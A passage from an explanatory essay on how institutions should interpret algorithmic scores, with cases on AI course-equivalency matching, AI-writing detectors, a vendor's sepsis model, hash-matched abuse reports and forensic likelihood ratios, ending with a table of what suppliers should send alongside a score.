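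The random pairs are the weak point because the study had no list of pairs that faculty had examined and rejected, so it had to use pairs that nobody had linked. Choosing courses at the same level made the comparison somewhat harder, but most random pairs, such as ceramics and calculus, are still so different that reviewers don't need help with them. Reviewers need help with pairs like "Topics in Algebra" and "Elements of Algebra", and a cut-off that separates algebra from ceramics may still accept the two algebra courses as a match.

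Searching for the best match makes the problem worse. Suppose only one in 1,000 unsuitable pairs scores above 0.547, and a college offers 1,000 courses, none of which matches the one a student has taken. If the pairs behave independently, the chance that at least one course scores above the cut-off is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63 per cent

A cut-off that is almost never wrong about a single random pair can be wrong more than half the time about the highest-scoring pair out of a thousand.

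With the cut-off in place, the software found 2,787,526 possible new pairs, nearly 18 times as many as SUNY had. It suggested an equivalent for roughly 45 per cent of all the combinations of a course and another college in the data. Many of these pairs may be valid, because colleges have never had time to look for most equivalents. The researchers assumed that people would accept 61 per cent, the average from the surveys, and projected about 1.7 million new agreements.

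Kwak and colleagues call this a conservative estimate because the new method is more accurate than the one in the surveys. But the 61 per cent came from people who could choose among seven courses, whereas each new pair is a single suggestion to accept or refuse. SBERT ranked the known match first much less often than in the top five, so participants who saw only its first suggestion would probably have accepted a match less often. Kwak and colleagues also acknowledge that people may be stricter when real students' credits depend on the answer, and that they do not know whether this would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

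A college outside SUNY could not simply adopt 0.547, because the number depends on matrices that the software learned from SUNY's agreements. A college with no agreements could not use the method at all.

### What CourseWise adds to the number

CourseWise shows reviewers a similarity value, a justification for each suggested equivalency and an "articulated by" record of colleges that have already accepted similar credits, according to Walden. Staff approve or deny the suggestion. According to NASH's *Transforming Transfer Pathways Through Artificial Intelligence*, the software also has separate controls for a whole system, a campus or a department, so a mathematics department could presumably still make its own decisions.

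NASH (2025), an association of public university systems and a partner in the project, reported in December 2025 that the participating systems had more than 120 campuses. It also names Pardos as the founder of Equivalence Systems, the company behind CourseWise. Pardos co-wrote the 2026 study, so he helped measure the accuracy of a method he has an interest in selling.

A written justification helps only if the reviewer can check it. She can check "both courses cover limits, derivatives and integrals" against the syllabus, but not "strong conceptual overlap".

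The record of other colleges' decisions could be even better, because people made those decisions and may have read a syllabus that the software never had. The record may also make reviewers more willing to use the software. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025), a meta-analysis of ways to reduce algorithm aversion, lists telling people how many others found an algorithm useful as one of the most promising.

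Showing colleges each other's approvals can also spread mistakes. Suppose the software suggests a poor match and a busy registrar at one college approves it. A second college sees the suggestion and the first approval, and approves it too. If three more colleges do the same, a sixth will see five approvals that all rest on the software's suggestion and one hurried decision. The radiologists who treated the model's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own made a similar mistake. CourseWise could reduce the risk by recording who made each college's decision, whether the college saw the suggestion before deciding, and which version of the syllabus that person read.

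Nobody has published a test of whether reviewers decide better with these additions than with a similarity value alone. The surveys measured acceptance of suggestions from an older model. A fair test would give one group of reviewers only the number, a second group the number and a justification, and a third group both of these and the record of decisions. It would include pairs that experts had examined and rejected, to measure separately how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions.

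### Checking a sample instead of every pair

Kwak and colleagues suggest that colleges could have a faculty committee audit a sample of the software's equivalencies and give feedback, instead of approving every pair by hand. They note that the Council of Regional Accrediting Commissions, which represents American accreditors, has encouraged colleges to use AI to find new equivalencies.

The arithmetic supports them, since 2.8 million pairs at five minutes each would take more than 230,000 hours. Delay also does harm. Daniel Knox of NASH told GovTech that enrolments rise when campuses cut processes such as credit evaluation from an average of 45 days to two or three.

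But the committee would no longer be a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, because pairs outside the sample would take effect without anyone's approval. The researchers' projection implies that faculty and staff would reject about 1.1 million of the new pairs. If a college activated all the new pairs, auditing a few hundred would leave most of the bad matches in place.

It would be safer to audit first. A college could sort the pairs into bands by similarity score, have faculty judge 200 from each band without seeing the score, and let the software approve pairs only in bands where faculty accepted nearly all of them. If faculty accepted 196 of 200 pairs above 0.90 but only 110 of 200 between 0.55 and 0.65, the software could approve the upper band while people kept deciding the lower one. The college could then use its own faculty's judgments to explain the cut-off to them. Refusals should still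 go to a person, as in Nowak's rule for aid.

Some colleges have gone further than sampling. *AI-Supported Credit Mobility* (Kilgore and Boeding, 2025) surveyed 119 American institutions, 17 of which used AI in the credit transfer process. At three of them, the AI read another institution's transcript and recommended equivalencies to a person. At three others, it decided equivalencies without human involvement, and two did both. Only 6 per cent of the institutions that received the survey responded, so these figures show that both practices exist but not how common they are.

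Respondents also worried that students would mistake a recommendation for a guarantee. This matters more now that NASH and its partners are testing a planner that builds individual transfer plans for students. A student may choose a course this autumn because the planner predicts that a university will accept it in two years. If nobody at the university has agreed to accept it, the plan should label acceptance as a prediction. If the university later refuses, she could work out what to dispute or study from a reason such as "your course did not cover proofs", but not from a similarity score of 0.51.

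### Universities and AI-writing percentages

A lecturer who opens a student's essay in detection software may see "40% AI". Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, defines its percentage as the share of the qualifying text that its model judges to be AI-generated, so the score does not mean there is a 40% chance that the student cheated. The lecturer also has less to examine than the exam reviewer does, because the software can highlight sentences but nothing in them proves who wrote them.

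*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) reviews tests of detectors of AI-generated text. In 2023 Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested fourteen detectors and found them less than 80 per cent accurate overall. The detectors missed about half of the AI-generated passages that somebody had edited or paraphrased. In 2026 Van Vlasselaer and colleagues reported much better results, with few false alarms, for four detectors on 160 documents, but still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in a high-stakes decision.

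The errors can also depend on who is writing. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent as AI-written. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Newer detectors may have narrowed this gap, but a university that receives only a percentage score cannot tell whether its detector has done so for its own students.

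Topaz and Bahl focus on exam marks from an economics course at Brown University. In spring 2026 the professor set a take-home midterm and then a supervised final. Among the 59 students who completed both, the average mark fell from 95.7 to 48.8, and the professor concluded that at least 50 of the 86 students who had taken the midterm had used AI. The correlation between the two marks was only 0.06. In simulated classes where nobody had help but nerves or a harder final lowered the marks, the correlation was usually between 0.4 and 0.7.

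The midterm marks therefore seem to have been almost useless for predicting how a student would do in the final. Unauthorised help would explain that, but so would a final that tested quite different material. Even if AI was the cause, Topaz and Bahl say that the marks cannot show which students used it or justify sanctions by themselves. The professor voided the midterm for the whole class, so he did not need to identify anyone. Expelling a student would have required evidence about that student, such as earlier drafts or an oral examination on the answers.

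### A vendor's sepsis score

Hospitals usually have plenty of evidence about a patient but may lack evidence about the score. Epic, a large supplier of American hospital records software, built a proprietary model to estimate sepsis risk, which hundreds of hospitals used. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

Epic had reported that the model would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not between 76 and 83 per cent of the time. At Michigan it did so 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the results for every 1,000 stays were roughly these:

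| | Stays |
|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 66 |
| Alerts | 181 |
| Alerts for patients who developed sepsis | 22 |
| Patients with sepsis and no alert | 44 |

A nurse at the bedside could examine the patient, so she was better placed than the admissions officer, who had only a score of 0.82. But she could not have learned from her own patients that seven of every eight alerts were false, or that the model missed two thirds of the cases, because working that out required thousands of records. Epic disputed the study's conclusions and later rebuilt the model, advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A hospital whose staff can check the evidence in each case also needs proof that the score works on its own patients, and it can easily overlook that need.

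### Reports that nobody at the platform has read

American law requires online platforms that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to police. Software finds much of this material by computing a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each file and comparing it with the hashes of known images. A match is strong evidence that the two files are the same. A classifier only estimates whether a new image is abuse material, so police need to know which method produced a report.

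An institution that receives only a score also needs to know whether a person has looked at the material behind it. In *United States v. Wilson*, Google's software had used hash values to match four email attachments to images that Google employees had classified earlier, but no employee had opened the attachments. An investigator in San Diego opened them without a warrant. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that this was unlawful, because he had learned more from viewing the files than Google had from the match. Other appeals courts have allowed police to open files without a warrant on the basis of a hash match, so the rule depends on where the police are.

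Where courts follow *Wilson*, police may need a warrant to examine evidence they already hold. Police could have opened the file at once if a platform employee had viewed it and this was noted in the report. Skipping that review saves the platform a few seconds of an employee's time, but the receiving institution may then spend hours on a warrant application. However, viewing such material harms employees, which is a better reason than saving time for a platform to leave the task to software.

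### How forensic scientists report a number

Forensic scientists have long had to send numbers to an institution that must make the decision itself. Many of them report a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the findings are under two competing explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(findings | prosecution's explanation) / P(findings | defence's explanation)

Suppose a shoe mark at a burglary matches the defendant's shoe. A match is practically certain if his shoe made the mark, and has a 1 in 100 chance if somebody else's did. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.01 = 100, so a match is 100 times as probable if his shoe made the mark as it is if somebody else's did.

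This does not mean that the probability that his shoe made the mark is 99 per cent. That also depends on the other evidence:

odds after the findings = likelihood ratio × odds before the findings

If the other evidence makes the odds 1 to 1,000, the match raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. If the odds are already even, the match raises the probability to 99 per cent. The expert has not heard the witnesses and should not estimate those earlier odds, so she reports the factor of 100 and leaves the verdict to the court.

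In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes issued a shared guideline for such reports. Experts following it should state both explanations and the background information they relied on, and should report the probability of the findings, not of guilt. The guideline includes a scale for converting ratios into phrases. For example, a ratio between 100 and 1,000 becomes "moderately strong support". This lets a court compare reports from two laboratories.

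A score supplier could do the same. In the earlier example, the proctoring company had calibrated its score of 0.82 on sessions of which 2 per cent involved help, so the recording raised the odds of help from about 0.02 to about 4.6, a likelihood ratio of about 220. A college with a different base rate could multiply its own starting odds of help by about 220, which it could not do with the 0.82 alone.

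Having to name the alternative would also expose weak comparisons. A similarity above 0.547 may be far more probable for equivalent courses than for random ones, but only slightly more probable than for near misses such as the two algebra courses. If a detector flags 80 per cent of AI-written essays and 2 per cent of honest essays by native speakers, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 40 for native speakers. If it flags 61 per cent of honest essays by non-native speakers, the ratio for them is 1.3, so a flag is almost no evidence of AI use.

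Courts and statisticians have found problems with the method. In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal overturned a murder conviction in which an expert on shoe marks had calculated a ratio from uncertain data and left the calculation out of his report. Lund and Iyer, of the US standards agency NIST, argued in 2017 that an expert's ratio depends on her modelling choices, so a court should not adopt it without learning how much those choices affect it. Jurors may also misread a ratio of 100 as a 99 per cent chance of guilt. A standard form of report gives the other side something specific to challenge, though it does not correct bad data.

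### What should travel with a score

A receiving institution can write these items into its contract with the supplier:

| What to send | Exam session | Course match |
|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | Probability that somebody helped the candidate | Similarity of two course descriptions, not a probability |
| The cases behind it, and their base rate | Home exams in 2025, of which 2% involved help | SUNY's agreements, compared with random pairs |
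| Evidence the recipient can open | The recording, from 46:30 to 48:00 | Both syllabuses, with credit hours |
| What nobody has established | What the second voice says | Whether the outside course covers proofs |
| Who has looked, and when | One proctor, after seeing the score | Two colleges, one before seeing the suggestion |
| Error rates, overall and by group | False flags in quiet and shared homes | Share of suggestions faculty reject, by subject |
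| Model version and any threshold | Version 4.1, review above 0.60 | A cut-off of 0.547, set for SUNY |
| A reason the person can answer | "We heard a second voice at minute 47" | "Your course did not cover proofs" |
| Where to send corrections | A named contact who can reopen the case | The department that made the decision |

The last item is the easiest to forget. When a university learns that the voice came from a radio, the proctoring company should learn this too, or the company will keep flagging candidates with noisy neighbours and sending the results to other universities. Every institution that received the first score also needs the correction.

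Suppliers cannot always send everything. A recording may show a candidate's family, and a detailed account of what triggers a flag could help people avoid being flagged. A supplier can often deal with this by letting a named reviewer open the evidence on the supplier's own system, or by having an independent auditor confirm the error rates. The supplier also has to keep what it sends short enough for somebody to read.

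The evidence an institution lacks should limit what it does with a score. If it has no proof that the score works in its own setting, it can use the score to choose which files to open first, provided it still opens the others. It should not refuse, accuse or penalise anyone without evidence about that particular person, however high the score is. The admissions officer who receives only "0.82" can ask the testing organisation for the recording and ask the candidate what happened. If neither can tell her anything more, she should treat the certificate as valid.
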